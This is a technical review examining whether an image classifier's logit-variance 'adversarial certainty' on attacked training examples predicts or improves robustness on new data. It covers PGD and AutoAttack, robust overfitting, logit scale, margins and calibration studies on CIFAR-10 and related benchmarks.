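# Adversarial certainty: whether a classifier's confidence on adversarial training examples predicts its robustness on new data

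## Adversarial training, robust overfitting and two kinds of overconfidence

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes. An adversarial example is a picture with small, deliberate changes, often too faint for a person to notice, that can make the network choose the wrong class. The most common defence is adversarial training, in which an attack generates new adversarial examples against the network at every step, and the network trains on them. This defence works, but late in training the network usually keeps improving on attacked versions of its training images while getting worse on attacked versions of new images.

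Zhang, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization*, proposed overconfidence as a possible cause of robust overfitting. Their measure of it, adversarial certainty, is roughly how widely the network's class scores are spread on its adversarial training examples. The proposal contains two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that this certainty predicts robustness on new images, and the second is that lowering it makes a network more robust.

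### Attacks within a limit

Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 255. An attacker can usually change all of these numbers at once, but none by more than 8. When the values are rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, this limit becomes $\epsilon = 8/255$, or about 0.031. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where the norm is the size of the largest change to any single value.

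An ordinary classifier has no resistance to adversarial attacks. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, an ordinary model included for comparison correctly classifies 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images and 0.0% of attacked ones.

The images themselves don't seem to make this result inevitable. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images from different classes is 0.212 apart, nearly seven times the attacker's limit. They also proved that whenever classes are more than twice the limit apart, some classifier is both accurate and robust. They measured only the images in the dataset, so it doesn't strictly follow that a classifier could be perfectly robust on new photographs. Still, they blamed training methods, which left large gaps between training and test performance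 in their experiments.

### From scores to attacks

For each image the network computes one raw score per class, $z_1, \dots, z_m$. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come to about 67%, 24% and 9%. If the logits double to 4, 2 and 0, the ranking stays the same but the top probability rises to 87%. Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing, because confidence depends on the differences between the logits.

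Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true class. The loss is near zero when the network gives the true class almost all the probability, and it grows without bound as that probability shrinks. An attacker wants the opposite, a perturbation that makes the loss large. Projected gradient descent (PGD) looks for one by repeating a simple update:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\big(\delta_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\delta_t),\, y)\big)$$

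Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$. The attack typically starts from a random perturbation. At each step, it finds whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, moves the value by $\alpha$ in that direction, and clips any change that exceeds the limit. A common setting is ten steps of 2/255, which add up to 20/255, enough to move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other.

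PGD may not find the worst perturbation. It can miss an adversarial example near an image, so every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, and a weak attack overstates the network's robustness. The usual remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, which *Auto-ART* (2026) lists as APGD-CE, APGD-DLR, FAB and Square. The first two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, FAB looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and Square searches at random without using gradients. One adversarially trained network of Zhang and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 49.23% against 20-step PGD and 45.71% against AutoAttack.

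### Training against the attack

Adversarial training (AT) puts the attack inside the training loop. In its standard form, which Madry and colleagues set out in 2018, it aims to solve

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i)$$

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately for each batch of images. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images that PGD returns. This training changes the weights, so PGD must generate new adversarial examples for the next batch.

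Two variants of adversarial training appear throughout the literature. TRADES combines the ordinary loss on unaltered images with a penalty for predictions that change under attack. MART gives extra weight to the training images that the network misclassifies.

### Two things called robust generalisation

"Robust generalisation" has two easily confused meanings. Zhang and colleagues use it for test robust accuracy, the share of unseen images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. Others use it for the robust generalisation gap, the difference between performance under attack on training images and on new ones. *Does Order Matter* (2026), a theoretical paper, defines the gap as the expected worst-case loss on new data minus the average worst-case loss on the training sample. In terms of accuracy, the gap is training robust accuracy minus test robust accuracy.

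Suppose a network withstands attack on 60% of its training images and 50% of its test images, and after more training the figures are 90% and 50%. The gap between training and test robustness has grown from 10 points to 40, but the network is as robust on new images as it was before.

The gap can also shrink while the network gets worse. When Rice, Wong and Kolter put very heavy penalties on the size of the network's weights, the training and test curves matched almost perfectly, but test robustness ended up lower. A network that gives the right label very high confidence on attacked training images will tend to have high training robust accuracy, and the gap is the difference between that accuracy and test robust accuracy. A link between certainty and the gap is therefore much less surprising than a link between certainty and test robust accuracy.

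### Robust overfitting

Longer training rarely hurts in ordinary deep learning, but *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) showed that it hurts a good deal in adversarial training. The main CIFAR-10 experiment used a Wide ResNet, a large image network, and PGD with ten steps of 2/255. Training ran for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150.

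Just after the first drop, test robust accuracy jumped to its peak of 56.8%. From there it declined, and it averaged 48.6% over the last five epochs. Meanwhile the network kept improving on attacked training images, so nothing in the training figures gave the problem away. Accuracy on unaltered test images even edged up, from 86.1% to 86.6%. Rice and colleagues named the pattern robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried:

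| Dataset | Limit | Best test robust accuracy | At end of training | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

The ImageNet row is less reliable than the others because it comes from further training of a model that another group had released, and its final accuracy varied widely from epoch to epoch. The overall pattern is well supported, since it also appeared with TRADES, with a faster one-step attack and with a different way of measuring the perturbation. Larger networks showed it too, although they did better overall. Doubling the width of the CIFAR-10 network raised the peak to 58.2% and the final figure to 51.2%.

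The timing of the decline in test robustness suggests that the drop in learning rate causes it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with and without the drop. Test robustness held steady to the end of training if the learning rate was never dropped. When they did drop it, robustness began to decline at that point, no matter when in training they chose to do so.

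Robust overfitting doesn't require a sudden drop in the learning rate, though. Rice and colleagues tried several gradual schedules and still got robust overfitting, with lower peak robustness. On SVHN, where they started at a rate of 0.01, test robustness began to decline before any drop. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (2022) also reports falling test robustness at a constant rate of 0.01. The common factor seems to be a low learning rate, more than the act of lowering it. There are several competing explanations for why small updates would have this effect.

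Rice and colleagues recommended early stopping, which means keeping the checkpoint (the saved copy of the network) from before the decline. Choosing it by test accuracy would bias the reported accuracy upward, so they chose it using 1,000 held-out training images. On a smaller network, a PreActResNet-18, the checkpoint chosen this way had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on that set. Papers that report a "best" checkpoint chosen on test data therefore probably overstate robust accuracy slightly.

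Much of the apparently large advance of TRADES over AT came from early stopping. TRADES had reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but plain AT reached 57.7% at its best checkpoint under the same type of attack and with the same architecture. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, it fell to 49.4%. Any new method, including one that lowers certainty, therefore has to beat AT at its best checkpoint and not only at its last.

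In 2020, few remedies for robust overfitting improved on early stopping. Weight penalties and two kinds of image augmentation did not, but extra data did. With 500,000 additional images labelled by an ordinary classifier, the best checkpoint of the PreActResNet-18 reached 59.8% robust accuracy.

Data and scale have driven much of the progress since. The top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench was trained with 300 million synthetic images and has 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. Another entry, MeanSparse, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced that to 73.10%. The best entry for the PreActResNet-18, the size of network used in many of the adversarial-certainty experiments, has 58.50% robust accuracy and was trained with 100 million synthetic images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard,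 with a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. The newest dated from 2024.

### Confident and wrong, confident and right

"Overconfidence" can refer to two different failures here. One is high confidence in a wrong label, which is typical of ordinary classifiers under attack. Lowering the true class's probability to 40% may be enough to change the label, but the cross-entropy loss at that point is only about 0.9, compared with about 4.6 at 1%. PGD keeps increasing the loss after the label has flipped, so it tends to make an undefended network highly confident in the wrong class. For example, the network might label an attacked photograph of a cat "dog" with near-total confidence.

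The second kind of overconfidence, which the adversarial-certainty hypothesis concerns, is high confidence in the right label on adversarial examples made from training images. The attack fails, and the network still gives the correct label, "cat", a probability of, say, 95%. That confidence may be justified on these examples, since the network gets nearly all of them right. It counts as overconfidence only by comparison with new images, about half of which the same network mislabels under the same attack.

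Zhang and colleagues arrived at the idea of adversarial certainty by comparing the best and last checkpoints of a single adversarial training run on CIFAR-10. They attacked the training and test images with ten-step PGD and recorded the share of each class's adversarial examples that received each label. On training images, the last checkpoint put most examples in their true class, while the best checkpoint spread them more widely across labels. The best checkpoint's label distributions on training and test images also looked more similar to each other than the last checkpoint's did.

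This comparison is weaker evidence about confidence than it first appears, because it is based only on labels. The share of attacked training images that keep their true label is the training robust accuracy, so finding a higher share at the last checkpoint only restates robust overfitting. Testing whether confidence adds any information requires looking at the logits. The two kinds of overconfidence are easy to confuse there, because a network's logits can be spread just as widely when its answer is wrong as when it is right.

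## Measuring certainty on adversarial examples

Zhang and colleagues developed adversarial certainty in three steps. They drew heatmaps of the labels that a network gives to attacked images, summarised each row of a heatmap in a number called label-level variance, and then replaced that number with one computed from the logits. The heatmaps and the label-level variance mostly contain the same information as training robust accuracy. The logit measure contains new information, but it depends on the scale of the logits, which is unrelated to robustness.

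### Heatmaps of true and predicted labels

To build a heatmap, Zhang and colleagues took a checkpoint and attacked every image in a set with the same ten-step PGD as in training. The attack uses the gradients of the checkpoint under study, so the best and last checkpoints each face their own adversarial examples. The entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is then

$$\mathrm{HM}_{j,k} = \frac{\text{number of images of class } j \text{ whose adversarial example gets label } k}{\text{number of images of class } j}$$

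For CIFAR-10 this gives a grid of ten rows and ten columns, and each row adds up to 1. The training set has 5,000 images per class, so if 3,000 cats are still classified as "cat" after the attack and 900 are classified as "dog", the cat row has 0.60 in the cat column and 0.18 in the dog column.

Each checkpoint had one heatmap for the training images and one for the test images. The last checkpoint's training heatmap has a heavy diagonal because the model tended to keep attacked training images in their true class. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign of overconfidence. They connected the larger mismatch between this checkpoint's training and test heatmaps to the idea in learning theory that a model does worse on new data the more those data differ from its training data. In their view, a network trained on clear-cut adversarial examples is badly prepared for the more ambiguous ones in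 new data.

Much of this mismatch is the robust generalisation gap again, because the diagonal of each heatmap averages to the robust accuracy on that set of images. Only the off-diagonal entries, which show which wrong classes the classifier predicts, add information beyond the accuracy figures.

A heatmap also can't show how confident the network was about any image, because it records only the label with the highest probability. One network might give every attacked cat image a 51% probability of being a cat. It would label them all correctly, so the whole cat row would sit on the diagonal. Another might give its chosen label a probability of 99% every time but mislabel 40% of the cats in various ways, which would spread out its cat row. The heatmaps would make the first network look like the overconfident one, even though its probabilities are much lower.

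### Label-level variance

Label-level variance measures how unevenly a row of the heatmap is distributed. For true class $j$ and $m$ classes, the formula is

$$\mathrm{Var}_j^{(\text{label})} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left(\mathrm{HM}_{j,k} - \overline{\mathrm{HM}}_j\right)^2}$$

The square root makes this a standard deviation, despite the name. The mean $\overline{\mathrm{HM}}_j$ is always $1/m$, because the row adds up to 1. With ten classes, the measure is 0 when each label gets a tenth of the examples and 0.3 when one label gets all of them. Zhang and colleagues computed it for each class on the adversarial training examples and found lower values at the best checkpoint than at the last.

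How much of that finding is just accuracy? The following calculation is not in their paper, but it needs only their formula. Suppose the network labels a share $a$ of a class correctly and spreads its errors evenly over the other nine labels, so that each gets $(1-a)/9$. The correct label then differs from the mean by $a - 0.1$, and each wrong label differs from it by $(0.1 - a)/9$. The sum of squares is

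$$(a-0.1)^2 + 9\cdot\frac{(a-0.1)^2}{81} = \frac{10}{9}(a-0.1)^2$$

Dividing by ten and taking the square root gives $(a - 0.1)/3$ for any $a$ above 0.1, so in this case the measure increases linearly with training robust accuracy. A class with 90% training robust accuracy has a label-level variance of 0.267, and one with 60% has 0.167.

Real errors are not evenly spread, since attacked cats are classified as dogs far more often than as ships, but the effect on label-level variance is limited. If all the errors in the 60% class went to a single wrong label, its value would rise from 0.167 to 0.205, still well below 0.267. Accuracy therefore has the larger effect when it differs widely, as it does between the best and last checkpoints on training images. The best checkpoint's lower label-level variance is nearly a restatement of its lower training robust accuracy, so it can't count as separate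 evidence that confidence matters.

The measure also does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A class scores 0.268 if 10% of its examples are labelled correctly and the other 90% are all given the same wrong label, and it scores the same if those percentages are swapped.

### From labels to logits

One reason Zhang and colleagues gave for moving on from label-level variance was that it is a statistic of a whole class, which makes it hard to optimise. It changes only when an image's predicted label changes. A very small change to the weights usually flips no labels, so the gradient is zero and can't guide training. Logits, however, change smoothly with the weights, and each image has its own set.

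Their Definition 1 therefore uses the logits. Write $F_\theta(x)$ for the vector of logits that the network gives to an input $x$, and $\mathcal{A}(x; y, f_\theta, \epsilon)$ for the adversarial example that an attack $\mathcal{A}$ finds near $x$. The adversarial certainty of the network on a set $S$ of labelled images is

$$\mathrm{AC}_\epsilon(f_\theta; S, \mathcal{A}) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S} \mathrm{Var}\big(F_\theta[\mathcal{A}(x; y, f_\theta, \epsilon)]\big), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(z) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}(z_k - \bar z)^2$$

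The measure is the variance of each attacked image's logits across the classes, averaged over the images. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 have a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.67, while logits of 4, 2 and 0 have a variance of 2.67. This time there is no square root, and the measure has no upper limit because logits can be as large as the weights make them.

On the same adversarial training examples, adversarial certainty was again lower at the best checkpoint than at the last. Zhang and colleagues expected it to follow label-level variance, since the highest score decides the label. But the two can differ. The network that labels every cat correctly with 51% confidence has the highest possible label-level variance, though its logits might be quite close together. The paper's theorem uses a different formula, also called adversarial certainty, that depends only on robust accuracy.

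They also considered entropy and confidence, but chose logit variance because training to lower it gave the most robust networks. That is a sensible way to choose a training target, but it doesn't show that logit variance is the best measure of a network's certainty.

### Four measures of the same output

Several other common measures of certainty are computed from the softmax probabilities. The top probability is the probability of the predicted class, which most people call the classifier's confidence. Entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, is 0 when one class has all the probability and about 2.30 when ten classes share it equally, so lower entropy means more certainty. The probability margin is the true class's probability minus the highest probability among the other classes, so it is negative when the network is wrong.

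A fourth measure looks at first like a close relative of adversarial certainty. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, measured the spread of the probabilities around that of the true class:

$$M = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{k=1}^{m}(p_k - p_y)^2}$$

Two invented outputs show that logit variance can disagree with all of these. In the first, two classes have logits of 5, and the other eight have −1.25. In the second, one class has a logit of 5, and the other nine have about −0.556. Both sets of logits average to zero, and the first class is the true one in each.

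| Measure | Two classes tied | One clear favourite | More certain output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit variance | 6.25 | 2.78 | Tie |
| Top probability | 0.50 | 0.97 | Favourite |
| Entropy | 0.75 | 0.22 | Favourite |
| Probability margin | 0.00 | 0.96 | Favourite |
| Spread around the true class | 0.47 | 0.96 | Favourite |

Measured by logit variance, the output tied between two classes is more than twice as certain as the one that gives a single class 97% probability, because variance counts every pair of classes equally. It equals the sum of the squared differences over all pairs, divided by $m^2$. The tied output has 16 unequal pairs, each of the two leading classes against each of the eight others, with a difference of 6.25. The output with one leading class has only nine, with a difference of about 5.56. Softmax instead gives most of the weight to the largest logits. If the eight lower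 logits in the tied output fell further, its variance would grow without limit, but neither leading class could exceed 50% probability.

The tied output is plausible. On an attacked photograph, a network might assign similarly high logits to "cat" and "dog" and much lower ones to "ship" and "lorry". The gap between the two pairs raises the logit variance, but few people would call the network's answer overconfident.

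Low variance rules out high confidence, but high variance doesn't guarantee it. With ten classes and a variance of 1, no class can have more than 76% of the probability. At a variance of 6.25, the top probability can be anything from about 11%, when nine classes tie and one trails, to 99.8%, when one class leads and nine tie behind it. On real networks, variance and confidence probably rise and fall together much of the time, but the definition doesn't ensure this, so how closely they track each other has to be measured.

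Fakorede and colleagues added a term to the adversarial training loss that rewards a larger spread around the true class, whereas Zhang and colleagues wanted a smaller spread of logits. They applied the term only to attacked training images that the network still labels correctly, because on a misclassified image a larger spread could push the true class even lower. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 47.95% to 49.56%, averaged over three runs, and accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 52.78% to 53.43%. The larger WideResNet-34-10 gained a similar amount under AutoAttack, from 51.92% to 53.57%.

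One group raised a measure of certainty on adversarial training examples, another lowered a different measure, and both reported more robust networks. These results needn't conflict, because a single network could do what both groups wanted. Moving from the tied output to the clear favourite doubles the spread of probabilities and cuts the logit variance by more than half. The accuracy figures alone don't show whether the logit variance of Fakorede and colleagues' networks went up or down, but they do make it unsafe to say that "less certainty" helps without naming the measure.

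### The scale of the logits

Halving all of a trained network's logits doesn't change which logit is largest, so every image, attacked or not, keeps its label. Exactly the same perturbations fool the network, and its true robustness is unchanged. But its adversarial certainty on any fixed set of examples falls to a quarter of its original value, because variance grows with the square of the scale.

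The first half of this argument is well known. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) notes that multiplying a classifier's logits by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, changes neither its decisions nor its adversarial examples. The paper also proves that FAB, the attack it introduces and now a part of AutoAttack, returns the same result for the original and the rescaled network. The consequence for adversarial certainty is an inference from the definition and doesn't come from the paper.

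*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes a defence that relies on the same fact. The network multiplies its logits by a random positive number to mislead attackers who can see only its scores. A multiplier near zero makes the class probabilities nearly equal, and a large one concentrates them on the predicted class, but neither changes which class is predicted. Doubling the multiplier would quadruple the adversarial certainty computed from those scores.

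All the measures in the table depend on the scale of the logits, including those computed from probabilities. For example, halving the logits of the clear favourite lowers its top probability from 97% to 64% and raises its entropy from 0.22 to 1.44.

Scale can even change the robustness that an attack measures, though not the true robustness. PGD follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image, which is

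$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i$$

If the logits are so large that $p_y$ is almost 1, every coefficient in this expression is almost 0, and a computer may round the gradient to 0, leaving PGD with no direction to step in. Croce and Hein (2020) demonstrated this on another group's CIFAR-10 network in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, the paper that introduced AutoAttack. At the original scale, the gradient vanished for almost every pixel value, and 100 steps of PGD achieved little. Dividing the logits by a constant before running the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

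*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) reports an attack that also rescales the logits, used against a variant of AT that gives training images different weights. The attack rescales them only while it searches for adversarial examples. The scale makes no difference afterward, because the class with the highest score is the same at any scale.

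Two networks with adversarial certainties of 8 and 2 on the same attacked images could agree on the label of every possible image. Architecture, the penalty on the weights, the loss function and the length of training can all affect the size of the logits. A difference in certainty between two networks is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a difference in robustness, and any correlation across many models may partly reflect differences in logit size. This also applies to two checkpoints from one training run, because logits can grow during training without any labels changing.

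This objection weakens the claim about training less than the claim about prediction. Shrinking a finished network's logits can't make it more robust, but shrinking them during training can affect robustness, because their scale changes both the adversarial examples that PGD finds and the weight updates that follow. If lowering certainty helps, it must do so by changing what the network learns.

There are ways to take scale out of the comparison. One would be to divide a network's certainty on attacked training images by its certainty on attacked test images. Rescaling the logits multiplies both figures by the same amount, so the ratio stays the same as long as the adversarial examples do. Another would be to borrow from the loss that Croce and Hein designed for AutoAttack, the difference of logits ratio:

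$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{r - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $r$ is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. The numerator and denominator are both differences of logits, so shifting or rescaling the logits does not change the value. When the network's answer is correct, the value lies between −1 and 0. The tied output scores 0 and the clear favourite scores −1, which agrees with the ranking by top probability.

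### Right or wrong, and under which attack

Logit variance doesn't depend on which class gets which logit. If a network gives "cat" a logit of 5 on an attacked photograph of a cat and gives every other class −0.556, the variance is 2.78, and it would be the same if "dog" got the 5 instead. The definition uses the true label only in the attack, which needs it to compute the loss. An undefended network could therefore have very high adversarial certainty and a robust accuracy of zero, if PGD makes it almost totally confident in wrong labels.

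This does little harm late in adversarial training, when the network labels nearly all the attacked training images correctly and the average mostly describes correct answers. On attacked test images, about half of the answers are wrong, so the average mixes confidence in right answers with confidence in wrong ones. Reporting the variance separately for right and wrong answers would fix this without extra work.

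Work on selective classification, where a network may decline to answer when it is unsure, uses measures that do take correctness into account. One of them, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), a WideResNet-34-10 trained with AT on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 86.78% on unaltered images and 77.69% under 100-step PGD. Rescaling all the logits does not make their variance take correctness into account, as AUROC does.

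Measured certainty also depends on the choice of attack. When PGD perturbs a photograph of a cat, each successful step brings the leading logits closer together while the predicted label is still "cat", and the network usually becomes less certain. Once the predicted label has flipped to "dog", PGD keeps raising the loss, and the network becomes more certain of the wrong label. A stronger attack can therefore lower the measured certainty on one image and raise it on another.

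After each success, FAB moves back towards the original image, so its results lie very close to the boundary between two classes. At the boundary the two leading logits are equal, as in the tied output above. The top probability there can't be much more than 50% for any network, but the logit variance can still be large. Certainty figures from FAB and PGD therefore aren't comparable, even for the same network and images.

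Measured certainty also depends on which network the attack targets. Definition 1 scores a network on adversarial examples made against that same network. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) studies student networks that learn to copy the outputs of a robust teacher, and it reports the teacher's entropy on adversarial examples made against the student. Teachers with lower entropy on these examples tended to have students with pronounced robust overfitting. The teachers whose students did not overfit were less certain but could still classify the examples correctly. This result links one network's certainty to another network's robustness, and a teacher that is confident on examples made against its student may be much less confident on examples made against itself.

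## What certainty predicts about single images and whole models

Whether more certainty goes with more robustness depends on the comparison. Within one adversarially trained network, the images it classifies with the most certainty are usually the hardest to attack. An adversarially trained network is more robust than an ordinary one but usually less certain. The last checkpoint of a training run is more certain than the best checkpoint but less robust on new images. Across a large collection of models, more certainty on attacked training images goes with both a wider robust generalisation gap and higher robust test accuracy.

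All of these can be true at once, so findings about images are weak evidence about checkpoints, and findings about checkpoints are weak evidence about models in general. The adversarial-certainty hypothesis mainly concerns changes during a training run, but most of the large studies compare images or finished models.

### Images within one network

*Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues, 2021) reports two of these patterns in the same set of networks. The team trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training, using three random seeds. The ordinary networks correctly classified 94.5% of unaltered images and none of those attacked with the first two parts of AutoAttack. The adversarially trained networks correctly classified 74.0% and 41.5%, respectively.

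For each image, they subtracted the second-highest logit from the highest. They called this the logit gap, but "logit margin" is more common and avoids confusion with the robust generalisation gap. The adversarially trained networks had lower maximum logits and smaller margins, with many margins near zero and few above five. Yet within these networks, robust accuracy rose with the margin, so a large margin was a good predictor that the network would classify an image correctly under attack. In the ordinary networks, the margin did not predict robustness because the attack succeeded on every image.

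A short proof in *FragileFlow* (2026) helps explain this. If an attack can only change each class score by less than half the margin, it can't change the label, because the leading score and its rival can't move far enough to meet. Suppose that no perturbation within the limit moves a robust network's logits by more than 1. Every image with a margin above 2 is then safe. If the same perturbations can move an ordinary network's logits by 20, a margin of 10 isn't enough to guarantee that an image is safe. Adversarial training can therefore shrink the margins and still make a network more robust, as long as it shrinks the attacker's effect on the logits even more.

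The input margin is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label, and it is the quantity that matters for robustness. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, discusses how the two margins are connected. If a network's output can change by at most $L$ times the change in its input, then

$$\text{input margin} \ge \frac{\text{logit margin}}{L}$$

Halving all the logits halves both the logit margin and $L$, so the guarantee stays the same. Because of this scale problem, logit margins from different networks aren't comparable. Within a single network, the scale is the same for every image.

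This inequality gives only a minimum distance to the boundary, so an image with a small logit margin might still be far from it. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, tested whether the two margins put images in the same order. They called a network margin-consistent if, for every pair of images, the one with the larger logit margin also has the larger input margin. They proved that the logit margin can replace an attack if and only if the network is margin-consistent. Replacing an attack here means that, for every perturbation limit, some threshold on the logit margin perfectly separates the images an attacker can flip from the others.

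No real network meets this condition perfectly, so Ngnawé and colleagues measured how close networks come with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. It scores every pair of images +1 if the two margins rank the pair the same way and −1 if they rank it in opposite ways, then averages the scores. A τ of 0.75 means the two margins agree on about 87% of pairs. The team estimated the input margins by running the FAB attack on all 10,000 test images with no limit on perturbation size.

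The agreement was strong for 17 of the 19 CIFAR-10 networks tested, with τ between 0.68 and 0.82, and for all 13 CIFAR-100 networks, with τ between 0.74 and 0.85. A ResNet-18 trained with AT had a τ of 0.75, and its logit margin distinguished vulnerable images from robust ones with an AUROC of 95.4%. A threshold that caught 95% of the vulnerable images also flagged 23% of the robust ones, which is good enough for screening but not for guaranteeing that an image is robust.

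The two exceptions, with τ values of 0.28 and 0.43, were trained with methods designed to push images further from the decision boundary. Two networks are too few to establish a cause, but margins may become less informative when training directly increases them. If so, the same could happen to certainty when a method lowers it on purpose.

One of these exceptions had a robust accuracy of 63.9%, the third highest of the 19 CIFAR-10 networks. In general, Ngnawé and colleagues found that the strength of the correlation didn't depend on robust accuracy, so certainty can rank a network's images well whether the network is very robust or only slightly robust.

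Later work uses the margin as a practical tool. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes it as a common score for choosing which training images to attack in methods that save time by attacking only some. That version is the true class's logit minus the highest wrong logit, so it is negative when the network is wrong. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026) applies the idea to microscope slides of lung tumours.

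A classifier's confidence can come partly from features that have little to do with the object in the image. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied "inverse" adversarial examples, which are images altered to make the network more confident in the true class. On ImageNet, these alterations shifted the network's attention from the object to the background. The background was a useful clue for some classes, but for others, removing the background barely reduced accuracy or even improved it.

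None of this work tests adversarial certainty. Ngnawé and colleagues measured the difference between two logits on unaltered test images, whereas adversarial certainty is the variance of all the logits on attacked training images. Their result still shows that high certainty on an image is not necessarily a fault, because in a robust network it often means that the image is far from the decision boundary.

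### Robust networks and ordinary ones

In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared whole networks. They took 71 robust models from RobustBench and, for each architecture, trained a counterpart without adversarial training or extra data. They recorded each model's top softmax probability on unaltered images, PGD examples and examples from the Square attack, which uses no gradients.

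The robust models were less confident overall. Under PGD, many ordinary CIFAR-10 models were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right, while the robust models' confidence still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. Grabinski and colleagues also reported calibration error, which measures how far a model's confidence is from its actual accuracy. A model with no calibration error is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. These are the means for CIFAR-10:

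| Images | Ordinary models | Robust models |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Attacked with PGD | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Attacked with Square | 0.66 | 0.21 |

The value of 0.67 on unaltered images can't be an average calibration error in the usual sense, because a classifier that is right about 95% of the time and nearly always confident has an average error of only about 0.05. The paper's formula has an exponent that can give extra weight to the worst mismatches, which might explain the high values. The table is therefore stronger evidence of which group is better calibrated than of how large the errors are.

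The design also leaves some doubt about whether adversarial training was the cause, because many of the robust models had used extra training data that their ordinary counterparts had not. Some architectural choices, such as the activation function, also seemed to affect confidence.

A larger study, however, found no statistically significant correlation between adversarial robustness and calibration error across 326 ImageNet models (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Accuracy*). Mean calibration error was slightly higher in 11 adversarially trained models than in their ordinary counterparts, at 0.0068 against 0.0056, but the evidence for that difference was weak.

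The two studies don't necessarily conflict about certainty, because underconfidence is also poor calibration. If adversarial training makes networks less confident, it could reduce overconfidence in some and cause underconfidence in others. Grabinski and colleagues noted that robust models were consistently less overconfident but not always better calibrated on unaltered images.

Both studies also deal mainly with confidence in wrong answers, whereas the adversarial-certainty hypothesis is that confidence in right answers reduces robustness. The finding that robust networks are less certain than ordinary ones doesn't show that making a robust network even less certain would make it more robust.

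### Checkpoints from one training run

The comparison closest to the hypothesis is between checkpoints. Zhang and colleagues found that certainty rose between the best and last checkpoints, and Seguin and colleagues recorded a similar rise in maximum logits. For most of adversarial training, the maximum logits on the training images stayed low, with a long tail of high values. Late in the run, most of them rose together. On test images, the long-tailed pattern remained at the end. Seguin and colleagues suggested that this might be related to robust overfitting.

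These observations fit the hypothesis, but comparing checkpoints is a weak test of it. With only two checkpoints, any quantity that differs between them has a perfect rank correlation with test robust accuracy, either +1 or −1. Adding more checkpoints from the same run helps less than it might seem to, because anything that changes steadily during robust overfitting will appear to predict the decline in test robustness, whether or not it contributes to that decline.

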